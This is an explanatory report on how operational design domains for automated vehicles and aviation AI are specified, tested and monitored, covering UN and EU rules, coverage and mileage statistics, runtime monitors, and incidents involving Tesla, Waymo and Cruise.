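The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 at its session of 22–26 June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The regulation falls under the 1958 agreement on mutual recognition, and the companion GTR falls under the 1998 agreement. Regulation No. 185 can take effect only after the parties to the 1958 agreement have had time to object. Under the United Nations notice of 30 July, that period ends on about 30 January 2027. Unless too many parties object, the regulation takes effect on the day it counts as adopted under the agreement, and no maker can obtain an approval under it before then. Parties that object, or that announce they will not apply it yet, are not bound.

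The two texts are largely the same in substance. A manufacturer that has been through the EU procedure will already know all their main requirements, but approval under these texts depends more on the safety case and on what happens after approval than it does under the EU procedure.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. For the shuttle, one claim might be that it will not hit a pedestrian who walks across the hospital square in moderate rain. The argument could be that the shuttle keeps to 12 km/h in such rain, that it can stop from that speed in about 3 m without throwing its passengers, and that its sensors detect a pedestrian from well beyond that distance. The evidence could be wet-track tests for the stopping distance, and simulation and drives in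 real rain for detection. An assessor can then challenge a specific step in the argument or its evidence, for example if all the pedestrians in the detection tests were adults without umbrellas.

Independent auditors also examine the company's safety management over the full life cycle of the system, and the company's test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria, according to UN News. The rules assume that a vehicle's software does not keep learning and changing its driving while in use, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. Without this assumption, an authority would be approving a shuttle that might drive very differently in the hospital square next year from how it drove when examined.

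After approval, the maker monitors its vehicles and reports critical and significant occurrences. This can correct mistakes in the safety case, such as underestimating how difficult a kind of junction is, but only after the public has been exposed to the vehicle and, for the worst mistakes, after somebody has been hurt.

Under draft guidance for the new UN rules, a vehicle should be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and makers would have to explain how they determine and apply that standard. The EU compares the vehicle with actual manual driving, including by tired, drunk and distracted drivers, although makers must also take account of data on careful driving where it exists. The UN standard is more demanding but also vaguer, because official crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest.

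The UN rules require the system to perform the whole driving task safely throughout its ODD. They include an annex, listed among the drafting documents in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, on deriving the necessary driving skills and test scenarios from the ODD. How a maker should describe the ODD is left to a further phase of work, along with improvements to the safety case, early-warning measures and systems that use a single AI model for the entire driving task. The group responsible has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Until then, two makers can describe similar domains quite differently, which will make it hard for an authority to compare how thoroughly each has covered its own.

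GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, asked for a correction to the draft guidance. WMG wanted a passage on safety cases to mention traffic behaviour separately, because the definition of an ODD does not include it. A second town might have streets and weather that fit the shuttle's table perfectly, but drivers who routinely park across the cycle lane, so a matching ODD would not show that the old evidence still applies.

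In a September 2026 working paper on the GlobalAutoRegs database, the United Kingdom identified a more basic problem, which is that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them and some assessments correspond to no requirement. This matters more under the 1958 agreement than in a single country, because the authorities that accept an approval rely on the one that granted it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) records that when Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also applied to those accepting an approval, the UK explained that they applied only to those granting it. Two authorities that measure the same brakes should get nearly the same number, but they may reasonably disagree about the same safety case. The guidance document meant to bring their judgements closer together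 is due for adoption only in March 2027, about two months after the regulation should take effect.

### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, so the shuttle's maker would not submit its ODD to a federal authority for approval before sale. Federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary. On 31 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited comments on an update to this guidance, which it will accept until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposed chapters include safety management systems, the safety case, and validation with advanced testing methods, so an American maker may write much the same documents as a European one.

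The GTR could narrow this difference, but it is unclear whether it will. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked only how the American position on the draft could relate to future domestic action. For now, the American system gets vehicles onto the road sooner and relies more on crashes and complaints to reveal a badly drawn domain. European authorities can object earlier, but they see only a sample of the evidence. In both systems, much of the necessary evidence about rare events becomes available only after deployment.

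### How much of a domain can tests cover?

The European rules let an authority judge test results by their coverage and set minimum thresholds, but they name no figure. It is hard to see what the figure should be. Suppose the shuttle's maker reduces the domain to seven attributes with four values each. Rain, for example, might be none, drizzle, light or moderate. The number of combinations is

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4⁷ = 16,384

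Running them all once, at ten minutes per test, would take 114 days around the clock, which is possible, at least in simulation. But the shuttle's original table has fourteen attributes. With four values each, they would give about 268 million combinations, which would take over 5,000 years to test at the same pace.

Testers often settle for covering all pairs. Seven attributes form 21 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 336 pairs of values to cover. Each test sets all seven attributes, so it covers 21 of them. A well-chosen set of 32 tests is enough to cover every pair of values, far fewer than testing every full combination would require. This works well for ordinary software, in which many faults need only one or two conditions to appear.

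The same 32 tests cover much less of anything that depends on three or more conditions:

| Conditions that must occur together | Possible combinations of values | Most that 32 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 336 | 100% |
| 3 | 2,240 | 50% |
| 4 | 8,960 | 12.5% |
| All 7 | 16,384 | 0.2% |

Suppose the shuttle's camera misses cyclists only when the road is wet, the sun is low and the cyclist is riding towards the shuttle. The tests would include each pair of these conditions but could easily never include all three together. The maker could then truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage even though the shuttle would be dangerous when all three occur.

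Coverage figures also depend on how each attribute is divided into values. Each "value" is a band, so one test at 3 mm of rain per hour counts as covering the whole range from 2.5 to 7.6 mm. Wider bands produce fewer combinations, so the maker can raise its coverage percentage without running more tests.

Passing a test once is weaker evidence for a neural network than for ordinary software. A network that detects one cyclist on a wet road may miss the next because of a different jacket. Coverage can show that the maker tested every part of the domain, but estimating how often the system fails in each part takes repeated tests.

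### How many miles would be enough?

The most direct evidence would be a long record of driving without serious harm. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If deaths occur at random at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none is

P(no deaths in n miles) = e^(−rn)

A high death rate would make a clean record unlikely. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the highest rate still compatible with n miles without a death is the rate r at which such a record would have a 5% probability. This gives r = 3.0/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 million miles without a death, for example, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 per 100 million miles.

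In 2013, human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show by mileage alone that an automated fleet does no worse, its maker would have to drive it about 275 million miles without a death, the distance n at which 3.0/n falls to the human rate. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs on the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

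Suppose the domain has ten parts, such as rain, dusk and school streets, and the maker must show the same thing for each part separately. It would need 275 million miles in each part, or 2.75 billion in all, which would take the hundred vehicles 125 years. That assumes the maker can spread its miles evenly across the parts. If one part makes up only 1% of ordinary driving, the fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles to collect enough of it. The European demand that risk be no higher in *each* safety-relevant scenario also requires a separate showing for each one, and there are usually far more than ten scenarios.

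The test is also very hard for safe vehicles to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet ten times safer would have a 74% chance of no deaths in a given part of the domain, but only about a 5% chance of none across all ten parts. An authority that required this proof would reject nearly every good system as well as the bad ones.

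For the hospital shuttle, deaths per hour are the more natural measure. To support the European Commission's indicative figure of one death in ten million hours, the maker would need about 30 million hours of operation without a death. A single shuttle running twelve hours a day would take nearly 7,000 years. A fleet of 1,500, the most of one type that can be registered in a year under the small-series cap, would take about four and a half years, and could start accumulating those hours only after approval. The maker would probably update the software often during that time, and after each large update it would be unclear whether the earlier hours still counted.

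So mileage cannot be the main evidence at approval, at least for deaths. Makers can get answers sooner by counting more common events. In a paper for the UN group in October 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission reported tests of such indicators on a set of driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash was paired with a stretch of normal driving, the crash could be correctly identified about 88% of the time from the distance to the vehicle ahead, and about 83% of the time from the time to collision. The results are encouraging, but the records came from human drivers. An automated system may keep a perfect distance from the car ahead and still have a weakness that neither measure detects, such as failing to recognise a person on the ground. Before near misses can stand in for deaths, somebody has to show that the two are correlated in automated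 driving as well.

### Testing by how often conditions occur

An ODD lists the permitted conditions but not how often each occurs, and the risk depends on both. Suppose the shuttle causes harm 5 times per million operating hours in rain and 0.56 times in dry weather. In a town where it rains during 10% of operating hours, the overall rate is about 1 per million hours. If it rains during 30% of them, the rate is about 1.9, nearly twice the risk under the same ODD.

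*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, published in September 2026 by Wiesbrock of the Berlin testing company ITPower Solutions, proposes adding the missing frequencies. Its first example is a system that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both have tested correctly, but a customer in Germany, which has about four cats to every three dogs, would experience an accuracy of 90.7%.

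The proposal applies the same reasoning to an ODD. An author first lists the elements of the domain and their possible values, as in any ODD, and then attaches a probability to each value. Wiesbrock calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology, where an ontology is a structured description of what exists in the domain and how its parts relate. Testers draw cases from it at random, so common conditions appear more often than rare ones. They can then calculate how many cases they need for a given quality target and confidence level. For example, by the same rule of three, about 3,000 cases without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

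The difficult part is describing how conditions depend on one another. Suppose it rains in 20% of the shuttle's hours and the light is poor in 10%. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 2% of hours. But clouds bring both, and the separate frequencies allow any figure from 0 to 10%. A complete table of such dependencies becomes unmanageable as the number of attributes grows. Wiesbrock's method needs only the separate frequencies and a description of the known dependencies, such as that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then computes a full set of joint probabilities that agrees with both. The paper demonstrates the method on automatic train operation, where one description has to cover tracks, signals, weather and people near the line.

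This addresses a weakness of combinatorial tests, which give a condition that occurs every day the same weight as one that occurs once a year. But a test that follows the frequencies too closely can miss rare, dangerous events. If a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 trips, a random sample of 3,000 trips will probably not include it. The overall score could then be excellent without measuring how the vehicle handles the event that people worry about most. An average can also hide a weak result, as 90.7% hides the 85% for dogs. The European rule on individual scenarios exists to prevent this.

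Testers can avoid much of this problem by testing rare, dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and then weighting the results by their true frequency. The maker would report both the failure rate when a child runs out and how much such failures add to the overall risk. But if the maker assumes that children run out once in 100,000 trips and the true figure near the hospital is once in 10,000, the estimated contribution is too low by a factor of ten, however many tests the maker runs. The authority therefore has to examine the assumed frequencies too, and the maker has an interest in underestimating them.

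The frequencies are at least easier to check after approval than a death rate. A few months of logs would show how often the shuttle drives in rain or meets children near parked vans. With Wiesbrock's method, testers can re-evaluate existing results under a new distribution, so if the town is wetter than the maker assumed, the authority could ask for a new risk estimate without new tests.

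## How does a system know it is leaving its domain, and what does it do then?

An automated vehicle has to keep checking the conditions in its ODD while it drives, using a component called a runtime monitor. The monitor measures each condition, determines whether it still holds, and estimates whether it will hold further along the road. If a condition won't hold, the vehicle has to slow down, change its route or stop.

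Suppose fog drifts across the hospital shuttle's route, where the table requires visibility of at least 100 m. The shuttle estimates visibility from the distance at which its laser scanner still gets clear reflections. The estimates jump from 104 m to 97 m and back to 101 m, so the software needs a rule for when to act on them. If it waits until the estimate has stayed below 100 m for five seconds, one bad reading won't stop the shuttle, but at 20 km/h the shuttle travels another 28 m into the fog before it reacts. A fog sensor further along the route could warn the shuttle early enough to wait at the next stop. Without that warning, it may have to stop where it is.

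### What the rules require at the edge

Annex II, point 3 of the European Commission's 2022 regulation sets requirements for most of these steps. The system must recognise its ODD conditions and boundaries, and determine whether conditions allow it to switch on. It must detect when any condition stops holding and respond. It must also be able to anticipate exits, though the regulation does not specify how far ahead. When it reaches a boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, and warn the on-board or remote operator if there is one.

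During this manoeuvre the vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless it has a severe failure, and stop in the "safest possible place" given the traffic and the road. It must signal what it is doing, for example with its hazard lights. It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. The system must also record the time, place and reason for each manoeuvre, along with the software version, so an investigator can work out how often and why a vehicle reached its limits.

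A vehicle can often take a milder measure before it reaches a boundary. The regulation's definition of a "control strategy" includes temporary restrictions such as a lower maximum speed. For example, the shuttle's rain rule limits it to 12 km/h in moderate rain.

The European Commission's March 2026 amendment deals with false exits, but only in automated parking. If a parking car appears to leave its ODD, perhaps because its position estimate is briefly wrong, and then confirms that it is still inside, it may continue its trip. This is reasonable in a car park, where the speed limit is 30 km/h, but at motorway speed the same tolerance could let a vehicle travel a long way on a wrong assumption.

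The UN's draft guidance also covers operation outside the ODD. It explains the new rules without adding obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to replace "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" and "the ADS" with "an ADS feature". The second change matters because a car may have one feature for motorways and another for parking, each with its own ODD, so it can leave one domain while remaining able to use another.

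According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE proposed a further clarification in April 2026 that, after an ODD exit, a feature must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not it relies on a person to take over. The proposal corrected a passage suggesting that features that don't rely on a person could meet a lower standard. GlobalAutoRegs also records an amendment that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer term is weaker and probably more accurate, because a car that has stopped in fog is usually safer than one driving blind, but its risk may be far from minimal.

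The guidance leaves makers much freedom in testing this fallback. A European Commission proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, encourages them to explain which scenarios they chose and why that number is enough. It drops earlier references to statistical methods for setting the sample size. One maker might test the fallback 20 times and another 2,000 times, and the authority would have to judge both explanations.

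### How far ahead must the vehicle see?

The duty to anticipate exits matters more as speed rises. If a vehicle travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

v × t + v² / (2a)

With a one-second delay and braking at the European target of 4 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers about 14 m before braking and 24 m while braking, or 38 m in all. At 100 km/h, the two distances are about 28 m and 96 m, so the total more than triples to 124 m.

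In fog with 100 m of visibility, the slower vehicle can stop with 62 m to spare. The faster one needs 24 m more than it can see. Turning the formula round gives the highest speed at which a vehicle can stop within the visible distance:

| Visibility | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 30 m | 43 km/h |
| 50 m | 59 km/h |
| 100 m | 88 km/h |
| 200 m | 130 km/h |

A motorway system whose ODD simply required 100 m of visibility would therefore be badly designed. By the time its monitor detected that visibility had fallen to the limit, a car at 100 km/h could no longer stop gently within the distance it could see. It could brake harder if the road were dry, but the maker would be relying on emergency braking to handle an ordinary change in the weather. A better ODD would link the permitted speed to visibility, so the car would begin to slow while it could still see well over 124 m ahead.

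### What can monitors detect?

Limits on place and time are the easiest to enforce. The vehicle compares its position with a stored boundary, called a geofence, and checks the time against a clock. The shuttle can use the geofence to confirm that it is on its mapped route. But the map shows the road as it was last surveyed. Roadworks that appear overnight are inside the geofence, so the check raises no alarm. The operator can load planned closures into the map every morning, which helps with scheduled work but not with a burst water main. The measured position may also be wrong. If it can be off by 3 m, the maker has to draw the geofence at least 3 m inside the true limit or accept that the vehicle will sometimes cross the limit without detecting it.

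Weather checks use thermometers, rain sensors, light meters and forecasts, which measure the air better than the ground. A dip in the road can stay flooded for hours after the rain sensor has returned to zero. The shuttle uses an air temperature limit to infer ice, so it will miss a frozen patch in the shade when the air is at 4 °C.

Sensor-health checks look for a blocked lens, a missing signal or two sensors that disagree. If the radar reports an object where the camera reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, and the vehicle can slow down until they agree. These checks readily catch a sensor that has stopped sending data, but they are worse at catching one that sends plausible, wrong data, such as a camera with a thin film of dirt on its lens that hides distant cyclists. Heavy fog can also degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, in which case their agreement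 is only weak evidence that they are right.

All these checks depend on somebody having listed the condition. Out-of-distribution detectors do not need such a list, because they look for inputs unlike the training data. A neural network produces an answer for any image, even one unlike anything it was trained on. A simple detector raises an alarm when the network's confidence in its answer is low. Others raise an alarm when the network's internal representation of the image is too far from those of the training images. A detector like this might react to the leaf-covered street in November.

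These detectors work better the more unusual the input is. OpenOOD, a public benchmark, measures how often a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. In the 2023 edition, one of the best methods for a large image classifier scored about 96% on images very different from the training categories, but about 78% on images that resembled them. A vehicle will often face the harder task, because most of a street scene still looks familiar when something unusual is in it.

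The kernel method that Christensen and colleagues tried on aircraft data could also serve as a monitor. It accepted only a few forbidden points, which would be missed exits from the domain, but in one test it rejected roughly half of the permitted conditions, which would be false alarms. In ordinary flight the false-alarm rate should be closer to the team's 10% target, since ordinary flight stays near the recorded conditions. But even 10% is far too high if every alarm ends a flight or a journey.

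A detector of unfamiliar conditions can also flag harmless scenes and miss dangerous ones. It may flag a van painted with a picture of a forest. It may miss a gap in a row of cones that leads into a work zone, because cones, asphalt and lane markings are all familiar. To recognise that danger, the software has to interpret the arrangement of the cones.

### How many alarms are real?

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it is right 99% of the time. Suppose the shuttle is outside its domain for one minute in every 1,000. Its monitor raises an alarm in 99% of the minutes outside (a sensitivity of 99%) and a false alarm in 1% of the minutes inside.

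Over 100,000 minutes, the shuttle spends 100 minutes outside its domain, and the monitor detects 99 of them. It spends 99,900 minutes inside, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 999 of those. So only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real. If every alarm stopped the shuttle, it would make about seven needless stops in a twelve-hour day. The control-room staff would soon expect each alarm to be false, and might let the shuttle continue when one was real.

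Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught every exit, about 91% of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make about half of them real. The maker could also require two alarms in a row before the system responds. If errors in successive minutes were independent, this would raise the share of real alarms to about 91%, and the monitor would miss two exits in 100 instead of one. In practice, errors tend to persist. Low sun that causes a camera error at 8:01 will probably still cause one at 8:02, so the second alarm adds less information than it would if errors were independent. Waiting for it also leaves the vehicle less distance in which to stop.

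A system should match its response to the strength of the evidence that it is leaving its domain. On a weak alarm, a shuttle could slow from 20 to 12 km/h and alert the control room, delaying its passengers by a few seconds. It would stop only if the alarm persisted or another sensor confirmed it. This works less well on a motorway, where an unexpected slowdown endangers the traffic behind.

The exits that the monitor misses may also be more dangerous than those it catches, because the same conditions can cause both the monitor and the driving software to fail. In the example in the first section, one minute in 1,000 outside the domain doubled the total risk. A monitor that caught 99% of that time and made it safe would remove 99% of the added harm only if the missed 1% were as dangerous, on average, as the rest. If fog hides both the edge of the road and the cyclist beside it, the missed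 1% could contain a large share of the harm.

### Tesla Autopilot and the driver as monitor

Driver-assistance systems can leave much of this checking to the driver. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Tesla intended the automatic steering for motorways and similar roads without cross traffic, but its cars let drivers use it on other roads too.

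In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, concluded in 2017 that the driver had relied too much on the system and that the car's design had allowed this. It recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in a very similar collision near Delray Beach, Florida. In 2020, the NTSB complained that Tesla was the only one of the six manufacturers that had not replied to the recommendation.

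A geofence could have prevented Autopilot's use on both roads, because a map can record whether a road has crossing traffic. General Motors used a geofence for Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that at its 2017 launch worked only on motorways the company had mapped. A geofence would have stopped inattentive drivers from using Autopilot on roads where lorries turn across the carriageway, though it would not have made them pay attention.

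In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It opened a new one into whether the recall had worked, partly because owners had to switch on some of the safeguards and could easily switch them off again. In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autopilot's steering with new cars in the United States and Canada. It now offers automatic steering through its supervised "Full Self-Driving" system instead, for city streets as well as motorways. Tesla has largely dropped the old limit on road type without ever having enforced it as the NTSB asked, and the driver still has to notice when the system can't cope.

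### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to notice when they are leaving their operating domain, so the software and the company's staff have to enforce its limits. In 2026 they failed to do so in several ways.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The failure was in the car's response to what it had detected. On the same day, Waymo narrowed what it calls the approved scope of operation. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This interim remedy did not require the car to be able to handle floods, but it withdrew service from some roads that were probably dry.

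Waymo's cars had more trouble with closed freeway lanes. In April, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A better cone detector would fix only the first fault, because a car with the second may detect the closure and still enter it to avoid another hazard.

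Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating their software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and changed the priorities. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in such a zone, which is sensible when detection is uncertain. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came after Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). However, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates a closed-lane incident involving three cars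 on Route 101 to 5 November, the day before the update. If this is what Rivers dates to 9 November, one of the dates is wrong and the evidence that the update failed is weaker.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into active construction zones. Another car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets. This was its second freeway halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

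On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes had no final remedy by the end of the month, and the cars are staying off freeways for now. The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this on 6 November.

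Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and by its own comparison its cars have fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers do. The cars are known to have entered closed lanes 24 times, but calculating a detection rate also requires the number of closures they handled correctly, which these reports do not include. The cars would have missed one closure in a thousand if they met 24,000 closed lanes, or one in ten if they met 240.

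It is also unclear whether Waymo counted a closed lane as outside its ODD. Freeways were inside it, and a monitor that checked only road type, weather and position would have detected no problem. To stay out of closed lanes, the car had to interpret cones and signs put out that evening. California's ban replaced this limit with one that a car can check on a map. The new limit is much easier to enforce, but it also rules out every freeway trip on which all lanes are open.

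### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping removes the danger from the vehicle's own speed, but the traffic around it keeps moving. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane in fog with 100 m of visibility. A driver behind it who is travelling at 100 km/h, takes a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 124 m to stop, and so hits the stationary car at about 50 km/h. The hard shoulder would be much safer, but to reach it the car has to keep driving, and perhaps change lanes, in conditions outside its domain.

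Moving to a safer place can also do harm. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. The car stopped, but its software did not recognise that she was underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor side collision, but here the only safe action was to stay still.

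In other cases a stopped vehicle has to move. If the hospital shuttle stops for fog in a narrow street, it may block an ambulance. The European Commission's rules allow an operator to have a stationary vehicle move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. A remote operator needs a working data link, however, and losing that link is one of the conditions that make the shuttle stop. Without the link, someone would have to go to the shuttle. If the maker provides for it, the rules also allow a person to drive the shuttle at walking pace by remote control from up to 10 m away, but an ambulance may not be able to wait for that person to arrive.

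Software that moves a vehicle out of the way must also recognize when the vehicle should stay stopped, because waiting too long may delay an ambulance and moving too soon may hit a child. Waymo designed its system to avoid impeding priority vehicles, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The same filing reports that cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again before the lights went out. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether Waymo's software update had fixed this, because most of the violations had happened after the company said the remedy was in place.

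The safety of a stop also depends on how many vehicles stop at once. During a blackout in San Francisco, Waymo's cars had to come off the road because they could not cope without working traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. A power cut, a lost data network or a sudden storm can take a whole fleet outside its domain within minutes. A hundred cars waiting at dark junctions can block the streets that fire engines need. A maker will not discover this problem by testing its fallback on one vehicle at a time, so the safety case also needs a plan for clearing the fleet from the road.

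## How do aviation, rail, medicine and shipping set such limits?

A car can usually stop when it reaches the edge of its domain, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a large ship may need several kilometres. Stopping doesn't apply to a medical test, which may return a confident result about a patient it was never meant for. The limits on AI systems in these sectors therefore differ somewhat from those for road vehicles in what they cover, who sets them and how they are enforced.

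### Aviation: one domain inside another

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) splits the domain into two layers in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions in which the whole AI-based system is designed to work. The ODD covers only the part of the system that contains the machine-learning model. A car maker's ODD is therefore closer to EASA's OD.

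For example, a camera system that finds the runway for a pilot might have an OD of daylight, paved runways and visibility of at least 5 km (these limits are invented). The neural network inside it receives images, not weather reports, so its ODD also needs limits on brightness, contrast and blur from camera vibration. The developer has to trace each of these limits to the corresponding condition in the OD, where one exists. An ODD range can be narrower than the OD's. If the network finds runways reliably only when visibility is above 8 km, its ODD is limited to those conditions, and the system has to work without the network between 5 and 8 km. Occasionally the ODD range is wider, because training on a wider range can improve the network's performance.

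Engineers normally check aviation software against written requirements. A neural network gets its behaviour from data, so EASA turns the ODD into requirements on the data. The developer collects examples across the ODD's ranges, records where they came from, checks their labels, and divides them into sets for training, tuning and testing. To find gaps, the developer can divide the space of possible conditions into small boxes and count the examples in each. The developer can then add simulated data to boxes that are nearly empty.

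The data should also reflect how often each condition occurs, because a different mix changes the error rate even when every input is within range, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. EASA concedes that reliable information about these frequencies is hard to get and that judging whether a data set is complete takes a lot of expert work.

### A worked case: avoiding mid-air collisions

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to PYCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of an impending collision and recommends a manoeuvre. The systems it imitates look up their advice in precomputed tables. These tables are too large to store easily on certified aircraft hardware, so PYCASX compresses them into neural networks.

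Its operating domain covers controlled airspace between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, with at most 0.06 other aircraft per square nautical mile, all of which must be aeroplanes that broadcast their position by radio. The domain includes every latitude and longitude, so location is restricted by type of airspace rather than by coordinates.

One network gives vertical advice ("climb") and another gives horizontal advice ("turn"), and each has its own ODD. The vertical network needs only the difference between the two aircraft's altitudes. The OD allows vertical speeds of up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network looks up to 60 seconds ahead. In that time, one aircraft climbing and another descending at the maximum speed would close a gap of 10,000 feet, the largest altitude difference in the ODD. Similarly, two aircraft flying head-on at the maximum of 600 knots each would close a gap of 20 nautical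 miles in a minute, the shortest radio range allowed in the OD.

These ranges show how much data the developer needs. Suppose the developer divides the altitude difference into 20 bands, each aircraft's vertical speed into 10 and the remaining time into 12. That makes 20 × 10 × 10 × 12 = 24,000 boxes. Most aircraft at these heights fly level, so even a million recorded encounters could fall mostly into a few hundred boxes. The boxes for steep climbs with ten seconds left, where good advice matters most, would be among those with almost no encounters.

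Some of the entries are less convincing. The ODD assumes that the pilot reacts in zero seconds, as earlier research on such networks did. Taken literally, this excludes every human pilot. Collision-avoidance systems now in service allow about five seconds for the first response, and an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, the minimum the OD requires, gains about 167 feet in that time. The ODD also assumes no error in satellite positioning, on the grounds that only uncommon events such as solar storms cause large errors. Jamming has made that assumption doubtful over parts of Europe.

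The column for distributions is mostly blank. Of the vertical network's 16 attributes, seven have a single fixed value and count as "constant". The other nine have no distributions yet because Werner and colleagues expect to add them after collecting the data. This is understandable but partly circular, because the ODD should guide the same data collection that will determine part of it. If the developer collects too few steep climbs, the ODD will record them as rare.

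Still, the new ODD improves on an earlier one for the same task. The earlier ODD, from the EU research project MLEAP, listed six attributes and no distributions. It did not specify the type of aircraft, so a developer could have trained on helicopters without breaking any limit. The new format treats unlisted conditions as irrelevant until someone checks, which is close to what ASAM calls the permissive default. It also can't express a limit that depends on another, such as a lower maximum speed under certain flight rules, although EASA's guidance provides for such links.

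An aircraft with no working transmitter is outside PYCASX's domain, but PYCASX can't detect it, and neither can any monitor that relies on the same radio signals. The limit has to be enforced another way, for instance by requiring every aircraft in that airspace to carry a transmitter and having controllers watch for those that don't.

### Where the European aviation rules stand

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not yet responded to them by 10 September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). EASA had also not yet published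 a second proposal, due in 2026, which is meant to apply the general requirements to individual parts of aviation.

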